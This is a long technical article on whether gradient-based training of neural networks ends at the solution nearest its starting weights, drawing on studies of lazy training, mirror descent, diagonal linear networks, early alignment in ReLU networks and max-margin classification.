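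In a follow-up, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. Distance from the start grew at least as fast as n^0.4, where n is the number of training examples, while the error on new images fell as n^(−0.43). At those rates, a network trained on 16 times as much data moves about three times as far and makes about 30% as many errors. A larger distance can therefore result from more data, which improves the model, or from wrong labels, which lead it to memorize more, and a researcher couldn't tell which had happened from the distance alone.

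The follow-up also compared pairs of networks that started from the same weights and trained on different random samples of the digits. The networks in each pair ended farther apart as the samples grew, even though both became more accurate.

These experiments show that training stays within a moderate distance of its starting point whatever the width. The nearest-minimum claim would predict this, but many other endpoints would also fit. The experiments don't test the claim itself, because nobody knows where the nearest solution of such a network is. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still lists why training keeps the distance small as an open question. The theory of lazy training answers that question for extremely wide networks, but the answer applies to ordinary networks only if they are lazy too.

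### Are practical networks lazy?

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested their predicted trade-off on LeNet, a small image classifier, using 500 or 5,000 MNIST digits. With 500 digits, the misfit fell linearly with distance until about a fifth of it remained, but with 5,000 the line began to flatten at about two fifths. At a fifth of the initial misfit, the output layer had moved by 25% of its initial length with 500 digits and by 50% with 5,000. The linear part agrees with the theory, but a layer that moves by half its length has changed a lot. The experiment also used Adam, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

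Chizat and colleagues tested this more directly by training VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while multiplying its output by factors from 1 to 10 million. As the factor grew, the accuracy fell significantly and then levelled off, which suggests that ordinary training at a factor of 1 was not lazy. Next they widened VGG-11 eightfold and another standard network, ResNet, sevenfold. The wide VGG-11 classified 89.7% of new images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. For the wide ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Both lazy networks did worse than two older methods that use fixed features instead of learning them, which score 82.3% and 84.2%.

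Part of that gap is due to slow training. The lazy VGG-11 classified only 61.0% of its own training images correctly, against 99.9% for the ordinary one, so it was still far from a solution. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a poorly conditioned linearized model, which in the theorem's terms means that β is many times larger than α. They cite a specially designed linearized network that reaches 77.4%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training of these classifiers is not lazy, but it doesn't show how well the nearest solution of their linearized models would perform.

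They found a similar difference in a simpler experiment that avoids this problem. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on data generated by a network with three. With small starting weights, the larger network's units turned towards those of the smaller one, and it predicted new data well. With large starting weights, training was lazy. In a two-dimensional version, both kinds of training fitted the data almost perfectly, and the lazy run moved very little. But lazy training predicted new data worse, and for the largest starting weights its error matched that of the linearized model. Staying close to the start was a disadvantage here because the task required the units to change what they respond to.

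These experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used image classifiers that started from random weights. Later work supports the same conclusion. Jin and Montúfar cite a 2021 study by Baratin and colleagues, which tracked the Jacobian during training and found that it changes in ways that resemble selecting useful features.

### Does training search only the tangent space?

*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post, uses the theory of wide networks to describe what training does in general. It summarizes the original hypothesis as the claim that a random network already contains a smaller network that is decent at the task, and that training strengthens this part and suppresses the rest. It expresses doubt that a random network contains anything as specific as a dog detector. It proposes that the "tickets" are instead the functions in the network's tangent space, meaning all the functions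 that its linearized model can produce. On this view, training discards the tickets that don't fit the data and picks one of the rest, effectively at random.

In a linear model, gradient descent can find the nearest solution and still choose a solution at random, because the starting weights are random and they determine which solution is nearest. In the example where the solutions form the line a + 2b = 5, gradient descent preserves 2a − b, so a random start leads to a random point on the line. If the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, the nearest solution has exactly the same distribution as weights drawn from that normal distribution and kept only if they fit the data.

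One commenter suggested finding the best-fitting point in the tangent space directly and comparing it with normal training. The author replied that researchers had done this for infinitely wide networks, and that the linearized versions generally do worse, "but not by a lot", on problems that mostly weren't very hard. The author also conceded that these models can't explain feature learning, because the functions individual units compute don't change. Chizat and colleagues' results suggest that the difference can be large for standard image classifiers, although slow training exaggerates it.

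Another commenter objected that if 100 examples require one answer and a single example requires another, the initial gradient points almost entirely towards fitting the 100, so it can't lead to a solution that fits both. The author answered that the proposal doesn't depend on the first gradient. Gradient descent on a linearized model takes many steps, and as it fits the common examples, their gradients shrink and the rare example's gradient dominates. The Jacobian stays fixed, but each row's weight in a step changes with the errors.

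A third exchange concerned dog detectors. If training stays in the tangent space and still produces a network that recognizes dogs, then something like a dog detector must have existed at the start. The author largely agreed, but located it in the Jacobian. The output's sensitivity to some parameter, or to some combination of parameters across all the layers, would have to vary with the input as a dog detector does. This is a much weaker requirement than a single unit that responds to dogs, but it is still a strong claim about random networks, and it holds only if they train in the lazy regime.

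### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The case for linearization is stronger in fine-tuning. The criterion κ is proportional to the initial misfit, which is small when a pretrained model already performs the task fairly well. The model's Jacobian also reflects features learned in pretraining, so a lazy run can use those features without creating them.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Malladi and colleagues, who proved that fine-tuning a language model can be lazy under certain conditions. A meaningful prompt was critical. For example, a developer might end a film review with "It was" and train the model to continue with a suitable word, which is close to what it already does. But Malladi and colleagues also found in experiments that fine-tuning isn't always lazy.

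Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore make it lazy on purpose, by adding a proximal term of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. If B is the largest rate at which the outputs can change with the parameters, they prove that after training for a time t

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2B‖f(θ₀) − y‖ × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without the penalty, the last factor is t, so the bound grows for as long as training continues. With λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the penalty reduces that factor from 100 to about 10. A second bound, on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized version, keeps growing with training time even with the penalty. A very strong penalty can also prevent the model from learning the task (the paper's example is λ = 50). The theorem justifies linearization for fine-tuning with a suitable penalty, but it does not show how lazy an ordinary run is.

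A perfectly lazy fine-tuning run may not end at the nearest solution if the optimizer is Adam, which can miss it even in a linear model. The formula for θ_lin can therefore mispredict an Adam run even though its approximation of the model is accurate, because it is based on a rule for choosing among solutions that Adam doesn't follow.

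## Mirror descent on image classifiers, a direct test of which solution is nearest

In linear regression, a fixed rescaling of the gradient changes the measure of distance under which the endpoint is nearest to the start. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, extends this to a large family of measures. Each version has its own measure, which is known before training starts. Researchers can therefore train a neural network with several versions and check whether each version's endpoint is the closest to the start by that version's measure.

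### How mirror descent works

The developer first chooses a potential, which is a smooth, strictly convex function φ of the parameters w. Its gradient, ∇φ, converts the parameters into a second set of coordinates. Each training step converts the current parameters, subtracts the step size times the ordinary gradient of the loss, and converts the result back:

∇φ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇φ(wₜ) − η∇L(wₜ)

If φ(w) = ½‖w‖², then ∇φ(w) is w itself. The conversion changes nothing, and the formula is ordinary gradient descent.

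*Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) uses the potentials φ(w) = (1/q) Σ|wⱼ|^q, with q greater than 1. The conversion raises the size of each weight to the power q − 1 and keeps its sign. With q = 2 it leaves the weights unchanged, so the method is gradient descent. Because each weight is converted separately, a step takes about as much computation as a step of gradient descent.

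For example, suppose the solutions again form the line a + 2b = 5, training starts at (3, 0), and q is 3. The conversion squares each weight, giving (9, 0). The loss gradient is (−2, −4), so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (9.2, 0.4) in the new coordinates. Taking square roots converts this back to weights of about (3.03, 0.63). With further steps, mirror descent ends at about (3.08, 0.96), whereas gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8).

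Each potential φ has its own measure of distance, the Bregman divergence D(w, w₀), which is φ(w) minus the value at w of the linear approximation of φ around w₀. For gradient descent's potential, this is half the squared Euclidean distance. Other divergences can depend on the order of the two points. For example, with q = 3 and a single weight, D(1, 0) is 1/3 but D(0, 1) is 2/3.

In the example, the divergence from the start is 0.31 for the mirror descent endpoint and 0.67 for the gradient descent endpoint. When q is 3, changing a large weight increases the divergence more than making the same small change to a weight near zero, so training mostly changes b. When q is 1.01, changing the weight near zero increases the divergence more, and training ends almost exactly at (5, 0). When q is 10, it ends at about (3, 1). For the new input (1, 0), the four trained models output 5 (q = 1.01), 3.4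 (q = 2), 3.08 (q = 3) and 3 (q = 10).

### Why the endpoint is nearest under the divergence

For a linear model and small enough steps, mirror descent ends at the solution with the smallest D(w, w₀). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* proved this assuming that training reaches a solution, and Azizan and Hassibi (2019) then proved in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* that it does.

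Their proof tracks the divergence between a solution w and the current parameters. Adding up the changes over all the steps gives

D(w, w₀) = D(w, w∞) + C(w)

where w∞ is the endpoint and C(w) collects the remaining terms. In a linear model, C depends on w only through the model's outputs on the training examples. All solutions give the same outputs there, so C is the same for all of them. The solution with the smallest D(w, w₀) must then also have the smallest D(w, w∞), and that solution is w∞ itself, at a divergence of zero.

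In a neural network, C varies between solutions because the model is nonlinear in its parameters. Azizan and colleagues prove that the variation is small if training starts close enough to the solution set. They assume that some solution lies within a small divergence ε of the start, that every gradient step near this solution points at least partly towards it, and that the model's first and second derivatives are bounded. With a small enough fixed step size, training then reaches a solution, and the divergence between that solution and the one nearest the start shrinks faster than ε as ε approaches zero.

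This is stronger than the factor claim that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved, because the endpoint approaches the nearest solution itself. However, the theorem doesn't give a number for a particular network or specify how close the start has to be.

Azizan and colleagues argue that heavily overparameterized networks start close to a solution. In their rough calculation, the squared Euclidean distance from a random start to the nearest solution is of order n/p, where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. The calculation replaces the network with its linear approximation and assumes that the smallest squared singular value of the Jacobian grows in proportion to p.

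### The experiments

Azizan and colleagues tested the prediction on two standard image-classification tasks. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 2 million parameters on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10.

They drew six random starting points for the MNIST network and eight for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. From each one, they trained with q = 1.01, 2, 3 and 10, using small random batches of data and a small fixed step size, until the network classified every training image correctly. The run with q = 2 is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This produced 24 endpoints for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. Then they measured the divergence from every starting point to every endpoint under all four potentials.

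The following results are for one of the ResNet-18 starting points. Each row uses one divergence, and each column is the endpoint of one training run.

| Divergence | Endpoint, q = 1.01 | Endpoint, q = 2 | Endpoint, q = 3 | Endpoint, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1.01 | **141** | 9,190 | 41,000 | 234,000 |
| q = 2 | 3,150 | **562** | 1,240 | 6,890 |
| q = 3 | 43,100 | 107 | **53.5** | 185 |
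| q = 10 | 6.83 × 10¹³ | 972 | 7.91 × 10⁻⁵ | **2.72 × 10⁻⁸** |

The smallest number in each row is for the algorithm that uses that row's potential. The other starting points gave the same pattern. For ResNet-18, the Euclidean figure (q = 2) was between 558 and 607 for gradient descent's endpoint and at least 1,230 for any other endpoint from the same start. For the MNIST network, the figures were 59 to 77 and at least 261.

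Endpoints from other starting points were never closer either. In all 56 combinations of a starting point and a divergence across both tasks, the closest endpoint was the one that the matching algorithm had reached from that start. Under the Euclidean measure, for example, each gradient descent endpoint for ResNet-18 was about 600 from its own start and about 2,800 from the other seven.

### What the experiments compared

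The experiments rank a few dozen endpoints. The solution set of ResNet-18 has nearly 11 million dimensions, and Azizan and colleagues acknowledge that searching all of it "is impossible". The table would look the same even if another solution lay at half of gradient descent's squared distance from the start. A stronger test would begin at an endpoint, move along the solution set towards the starting point, and check whether the distance can fall while the network still fits the data.

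The comparison between algorithms is informative because the endpoints share a starting point, and an algorithm's endpoint might not have been the closest to it under that algorithm's own divergence. But the other algorithms were minimizing different divergences, so an endpoint could be the closest of those compared and still be much farther from the start than the nearest solution.

The comparison between starting points is much weaker evidence, at least for the Euclidean measure, because a run that went well past the nearest solution would still end closer to its own start than to the others. Nearly all of ResNet-18's starting weights come from a normal distribution with variance 0.0001, so the squared distance between two random starts is about 2 × 11,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,200. Training then moves the weights by a squared distance of about 600. In so many dimensions, that movement is likely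 to be nearly perpendicular to the line between the two starts, so the squared distance from the trained weights to the other start should be about 2,200 + 600 = 2,800, which matches the measurements.

With q = 10, the choice of starting point hardly affects the divergence for ResNet-18. One endpoint had a divergence of 2.64 × 10⁻⁸ from its own start, and an endpoint from a different start had 2.66 × 10⁻⁸. The starting weights are so small that the divergence depends mainly on the largest final weights.

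It is also unclear whether the theorem covers these runs. The squared length of ResNet-18's starting vector is about 1,100, so gradient descent moved the weights by about 70% of their initial length. For this network n/p is about 0.005, but the rough calculation leaves out an unknown constant. If the constant is small, there are solutions much closer than the one gradient descent reached, but if it is large, we can't conclude from the calculation that the network started close to a solution.

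The experiments also differ from the theorem in their loss function. The theorem assumes a loss that reaches its minimum when the outputs equal the correct answers. Azizan and colleagues used cross-entropy, which, like the logistic loss, has no minimum at finite weights once the network can classify every training image correctly. *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently* (Sun, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) proves that when mirror descent trains a linear classifier on separable data with such a loss, the final direction of the weights doesn't depend on the starting point.

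The runs ended when the networks classified all the training images correctly. The settings that achieve this fill a region with an interior, and training can overshoot its edge. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with another classification loss, the hinge loss, which is zero once the model is confident enough. In the example, every setting whose three weights are all at least 1 has zero loss, and training starts at (−1, −2, −3). The nearest solution is (1, 1, 1), but gradient descent ends at (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3. Small steps, such as those Azizan and colleagues used, reduce this kind of overshoot.

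The experiments are therefore good evidence that the choice of potential determines which measure training keeps small in real networks, but weak evidence that training finds the nearest solution under that measure.

### Which distance a forecaster should use

Which solution is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and the optimizer determines that measure. From the ResNet-18 starting point in the table, four algorithms fitted the same data perfectly but reached four different solutions, each the closest of the four under a different divergence. A forecaster who looked for the solution nearest in Euclidean distance would be using the wrong measure for three of the four runs, even with the correct data, network and starting weights.

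The update rule for mirror descent determines the right measure of distance, so a forecaster can identify it before training. This matters because any solution is the nearest under some measure, so a measure chosen afterwards could be made to fit any result. But developers rarely train networks with mirror descent. They do use Adam, which has no fixed potential from which to derive a measure, because its rescaling of the gradient changes during training.

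The choice of optimizer also makes it harder to judge a finished run by its distance from the starting point. From the same start, mirror descent with q = 10 ended 3.5 times as far away in Euclidean distance as gradient descent, and with q = 1.01 it ended 2.4 times as far away. Azizan and colleagues found that ResNet-18 classified new photographs more accurately when trained with q = 10 than with gradient descent, but less accurately when trained with q = 1.01.

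### Accuracy on new images

On MNIST, the choice of potential made little difference, and all the networks classified about 99% or more of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, q = 10 was consistently the best of the four and q = 1.01 the worst. Azizan and colleagues found this surprising because q = 1.01 leaves many weights near zero, and researchers often expect such sparse networks to do better on new data. With q = 10, almost all the weights ended between 0.005 and 0.04 in size.

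In their 2022 paper, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on four networks, again training each one until it fitted all of CIFAR-10's training images. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Potential | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-v2 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1.1 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| q = 2 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
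| q = 3 | 90.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| q = 10 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 |

The gap between the best and worst potential ranges from 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. For RegNetX-200MF, changing q from 1.1 to 3 removed about a third of the errors. The choice among perfect solutions therefore affects behaviour on new data, although all of these networks classify most images correctly.

The two studies found different potentials to be best. On ResNet-18, q = 10 beat gradient descent in Azizan and colleagues' experiments but did slightly worse in Sun and colleagues', where q = 3 and gradient descent nearly tied for best. Azizan and colleagues used a small fixed step size and trained for much longer, while Sun and colleagues raised and lowered the step size during training. That may explain the reversal, but neither study isolated the cause. No theory yet predicts which potential will do best on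 new data, so even a forecaster who knows the right measure can't use it to predict the network's accuracy.

The effect of the potential can also disappear in very wide networks. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) studies networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. As the width grows to infinity, mirror descent comes to favour the same functions as gradient descent, whatever the potential. This is probably because each weight moves so little that any smooth potential is almost quadratic over that range. If the potential is rescaled along with the width, it again affects which function is learned, by determining how heavily training penalizes sharp bends in the function compared with gentle ones.

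## Two solvable models where the claim fails

In models much smaller than a ResNet, researchers can calculate where gradient descent ends and which solution is nearest. In one such model, linear regression with an unusual choice of parameters, gradient descent reaches a solution but generally not the nearest one. The other model is a linear classifier with the logistic loss, which has no nearest solution.

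### Linear regression with squared parameters

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses the diagonal linear network. This model can compute the same functions as linear regression, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts u and v. For the equation a + 2b = 5, a = u₁² − v₁² and b = u₂² − v₂², so the model has four parameters.

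Every parameter starts at the same positive value α. The squares cancel, so both coefficients start at zero however large α is. Changing α therefore changes the scale of the starting parameters without changing the function the model computes at the start. The value of α cannot be zero, because the gradient would then be zero and the parameters would never change.

The derivation uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficient βᵢ. By the chain rule,

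duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ

Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If Gᵢ is the sum of gᵢ over the run so far, then uᵢ = αe^(−2Gᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(2Gᵢ). Their product stays at α² throughout training, and the coefficient is

βᵢ = α²(e^(−4Gᵢ) − e^(4Gᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(−4Gᵢ)

The list of gᵢ is always a combination of the data rows, as in linear regression, so the list of Gᵢ is too. In linear regression from zero, the coefficients themselves are a combination of the data rows. Here, solving the last equation for −4Gᵢ gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), so the list of these values is the combination instead.

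This is enough to identify the endpoint. Among the solutions of some linear equations, a point minimizes a smooth convex function Q exactly when the gradient of Q at that point is a combination of the data rows. Woodworth and colleagues therefore look for the function whose gradient is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Integrating gives

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

If gradient flow reaches a solution, it reaches the one with the smallest Q. Q is also a Bregman divergence from the starting coefficients, with a potential that depends on α.

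### How the starting scale changes the endpoint

When α is large, which is called the lazy regime, each βᵢ/α² is small, and q(z) is close to z²/4 for small z. Minimizing Q then amounts to minimizing the sum of the squared coefficients, so training ends at (1, 2), as linear regression trained from zero does. When α is small, each nonzero βᵢ/α² is large, and q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|. The logarithm varies so slowly that minimizing Q nearly amounts to minimizing the sum of the absolute coefficients, their L1 norm, so training ends near (0, 2.5).

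Exponential growth explains the difference. The input for b is twice as large as the input for a, so the logarithm of u₂ rises twice as fast as that of u₁. If both start tiny, u₂ becomes large enough to fit the data while u₁ is still small. When the parameters start large, they only have to change by a few percent, and exponential growth is nearly linear over such a short range.

Reaching the L1 solution may require an extremely small α. For a + 2b = 5, the final value of a shrinks roughly in proportion to α. For a + 1.1b = 5, where the two inputs are almost equal, it shrinks only as α^0.18, so reducing a tenfold requires an α about 300,000 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small α is always enough to get close to the smallest L1 norm, and that some problems require an α that small. A moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest L2 norm.

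The scale affects predictions on new data most when only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero. With d coefficients, the L1 solution predicts well once the number of examples reaches a modest multiple of log d, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

The relative sizes of the starting parameters affect where training ends only if the start isn't tiny. Suppose u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂. In the large-start limit, training ends at (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2), but in the small-start limit it still ends at (0, 2.5).

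### The nearest solution in parameter space

The L1 and L2 norms above measure the coefficients, but the strict nearest-minimum claim is about the parameters u and v. Woodworth and colleagues test whether gradient descent minimizes Euclidean distance from the starting point in parameter space by comparing Q with the shortest distance the parameters can move to produce each set of coefficients. The table gives both results for a + 2b = 5.

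| Starting value α | Coefficients (a, b) after gradient flow | Coefficients (a, b) at the nearest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | (0.82, 2.09) |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | (0.031, 2.48) |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | (0.0004, 2.50) |

Gradient descent's solution and the nearest solution agree in both limits. Large α gives the lazy regime again. For small α, the start is almost at zero, and the shortest move that produces a coefficient βᵢ sets one of its parameters to √|βᵢ| and the other to zero. This adds |βᵢ| to the squared distance, so the nearest solution also has the smallest L1 norm.

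Between the limits, gradient flow's solution differs from the nearest one because gradient flow keeps each product uᵢvᵢ at α², and the products at the nearest solution usually have other values. With α = 1, gradient flow keeps u₂v₂ at 1, but it is about 1.17 at the nearest solution. The nearest solution also approaches the L1 limit much faster than gradient flow's solution as α shrinks. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that distances in parameter space don't fully capture the bias of gradient descent.

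With α = 0.1, gradient flow ends 1.491 from its start, less than 1% farther than the nearest solution, which is 1.481 away. But for the new input (1, 0), the trained model outputs 0.155 and the nearest solution outputs 0.031. So even if the factor claim held with a factor of 1.01, a forecaster could not use it to predict this output to within a factor of four.

### What depth does

In a deeper diagonal network, the coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D, where D is the depth. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for every depth from 2 upwards, gradient flow still tends to the solution with the smallest L1 norm from a tiny start and the smallest L2 norm from a huge one. But the solution nearest to a tiny start changes with depth, because producing βᵢ requires a squared distance of |βᵢ|^(2/D), which favours putting all the weight on one coefficient.

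At depth 3, this makes the claim fail even in the small-start limit. Suppose a model has three coefficients, a, b and c, which must satisfy a = b and 5a + 2c = 5 to fit the data. Gradient flow approaches (1, 1, 0), because its L1 norm of 2 is the smallest of any solution. But the solution nearest to zero in parameter space is (0, 0, 2.5), which has an L1 norm of 2.5 and uses none of the same inputs. Its squared distance from zero is 2.5^(2/3), or about 1.84, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0).

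At depth 3 or more, the starting scale α no longer has to be exponentially small for gradient descent to get close to the L1 solution.

### How far the diagonal model generalizes

The preference for a small L1 norm comes from the diagonal structure, in which each input has its own parameters. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, study ordinary linear networks, where each layer multiplies its input by a full matrix. The coefficients θ are the product of all the layers. If the layers start with matching weights and training reaches a solution, it is the one that minimizes

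L/(L + 1) × ‖θ‖^((L+1)/L) − θ·θ₀/‖θ₀‖^((L−1)/L)

where L is the number of layers and θ₀ the starting coefficients. With one layer, this is half the squared Euclidean distance from θ₀, apart from a constant. With more layers, it isn't a Euclidean distance at all. For a + 2b = 5 and starting coefficients (3, 0), one layer leads to (3.4, 0.8) and two layers lead to about (3.68, 0.66). From a tiny start, these networks end near (1, 2), the solution that the diagonal model reaches from a huge one.

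Nonlinear networks can't be solved this way, but the starting scale affects them too. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST digits, multiplying the usual random starting weights by different values of α. Every network classified all the training digits correctly. The error on new digits was about 1.4% when α was 2 or less and about 2.4% when it was 50 or more. Training only the output layer, which learns no new features, gave an error of 2.7%. The usual scale, α = 1, was just outside the lazy regime. A larger image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

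The scale of the initialization also affects the shape of the learned function. For wide ReLU networks that take a single number as input, lazy training fits a cubic spline. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments, a small initialization instead led to straight lines joining the data points.

### ReLU networks that start near zero

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j and aⱼ is its output weight. If all the weights start near zero, so does the output, and the error on each example stays close to the negative of its target for some time. Gradient descent therefore steadily turns the input weights of each unit with a positive output weight towards the sum of the inputs the unit responds to, each multiplied by its target. The length of wⱼ grows exponentially from almost nothing, so it stays small for a long time,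 but the direction of wⱼ can change quickly. The units line up along a few directions before they grow much, a stage researchers call early alignment.

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) follows the whole process for training inputs perpendicular to one another. After alignment, one group of units grows until it fits all the positive targets or all the negative ones, whichever exert the stronger pull. Training then stalls near a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero although the loss can still fall. Eventually a second group grows and fits the remaining targets. In an experiment with two examples and 60 hidden units, the loss barely changed for the first 5,000 steps, then dropped and paused again until about step 11,000.

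They prove that as the starting scale shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches a solution with the smallest parameter length. Since the start also approaches zero, this is the nearest solution. The nearest-minimum claim is therefore correct in this limit, for a nonlinear network that isn't lazy.

The nearest solution isn't always the one people would guess. In the two-example experiment, a straight line could fit the data points, (−0.5, −1) and (2, 1). The trained network follows that line between the points but has half the slope outside them. For an input of 4, it outputs 1.8 instead of the line's 2.6. The squared length of the parameters is about 2.7 for this bent function and 4 for the straight line.

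The theorem requires at least one unit with the right sign to respond to all the positive examples and another to respond to all the negative ones. For typical random starts, the width has to grow exponentially with the number of examples to meet this condition. In a narrower network, Boursier and colleagues expect the loss to reach zero, but not at the solution with the smallest length. They also cite a result suggesting that the theorem may fail for the leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative input.

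Early alignment can also prevent training from reaching any solution. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves this for sets of three points in which the middle one is much lower than the other two, such as (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1). Two hidden units could fit these points exactly. But if the initial weights are small enough, all the useful units align with a single direction, where they respond to all three points, and the network behaves like one unit. For the example points, training ends at the best straight line, which outputs 0.7 for all three. Adding a small unit with a negative output weight in any other direction would only raise the loss, so training never recovers.

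The failure occurs at any width, even in the limit of infinitely many units. It depends on each unit's output weight starting at least as large as the length of its input weights, which fixes the sign of the output weight for the rest of training. Without that condition, training on these three points does reach a solution, but Boursier and Flammarion found another dataset on which training still got stuck. In one of their experiments, the network ended up equivalent to five units when fitting the data required eight.

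Early alignment therefore helps when a function with a few directions fits the data, because the network learns a simple function even if it has many more units than it needs, but it harms training when fitting the data requires more directions than survive the alignment. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate starting scale may be the best compromise. They also suspect that the stuck networks may still predict new data well, since each seemed to find the best fit possible with its number of units.

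The theory mostly covers networks with one hidden layer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview of sparse solutions and their connection to deep learning, describes extensions to deeper ReLU networks as seemingly "widely open". However, Boursier and Flammarion note that experiments have found early alignment in more complex networks too.

### Classification without a minimum

In all these regression problems, perfect solutions exist at finite weights, even if training sometimes misses them. Classification with the logistic loss is different. For an example with input x and label y, which is either 1 or −1, the loss of a linear classifier with weights w is

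ln(1 + e^(−y w·x))

The classifier is right when y w·x is positive. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every y w·x and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights reach zero. The solution set is therefore empty, and no nearest solution exists.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size pushes the weights off to infinity while their direction settles down. After t steps, the weights are

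w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every example. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually determines the direction. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples.

The closest examples determine the direction because the loss makes each example contribute to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y w·x), which shrinks fast as the classifier becomes more confident. An example with a confidence y w·x of 7 has about 1,000 times as much weight in the gradient as one with a confidence of 14. As training continues and every confidence rises, the examples with the lowest confidence come to account for almost all of the movement.

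*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the separator gradient descent reaches depends on how fast the loss falls as predictions become more confident. A large family of losses that fall faster than any inverse power of the confidence leads to the same separator, but losses that fall more slowly do not.

### How slowly training forgets its start

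Unlike the endpoint in linear regression, the maximum-margin direction does not depend on where training starts, although the position of the weights does. For example, suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 1, and the weights (a, b) start at (3, 0). As in linear regression, 2a − b stays at 6. But the weights keep growing along (1, 2), so this fixed offset has less and less effect on their direction. The table shows the run with a step size of 1.

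| Steps | Loss | Distance from start | Angle from the limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 63° |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 35° |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 | 21° |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 11.7 | 12° |

Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all datasets, the gap between the current direction and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and the loss in proportion to 1/t. Halving the gap eventually requires squaring the number of steps, so the weight vector can still point well away from the maximum-margin separator when the loss is tiny.

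In the example, the limiting direction classifies the new input (1, −1) as negative, but the run from (3, 0) classifies it as positive until about step 13 million because of its starting weights. A forecaster who applied the maximum-margin theorem to a run that stopped earlier would therefore mispredict how it classifies this input.

A forecaster could instead look for the nearest weights that bring the loss down to a chosen level. This works with one training example, because training moves in a straight line towards those weights. It generally fails with several, because the total movement isn't parallel to the final gradient, as it would have to be if training ended at the nearest such point. The total movement is the sum of all the gradients along the way, and the mixture of examples in those gradients changes during training.

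The backward use of distance has a separate problem, because the distance grows without limit. In the table, the weights moved slightly farther between step 1,000 and step 1 million than in the first 1,000 steps, although the classifier was right about its training example from the beginning. The distance therefore mostly reflects how long the run lasted.

Soudry and colleagues observed something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the length of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5, while the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on the images it gets wrong. A developer watching only that loss would have concluded that the network was getting worse.

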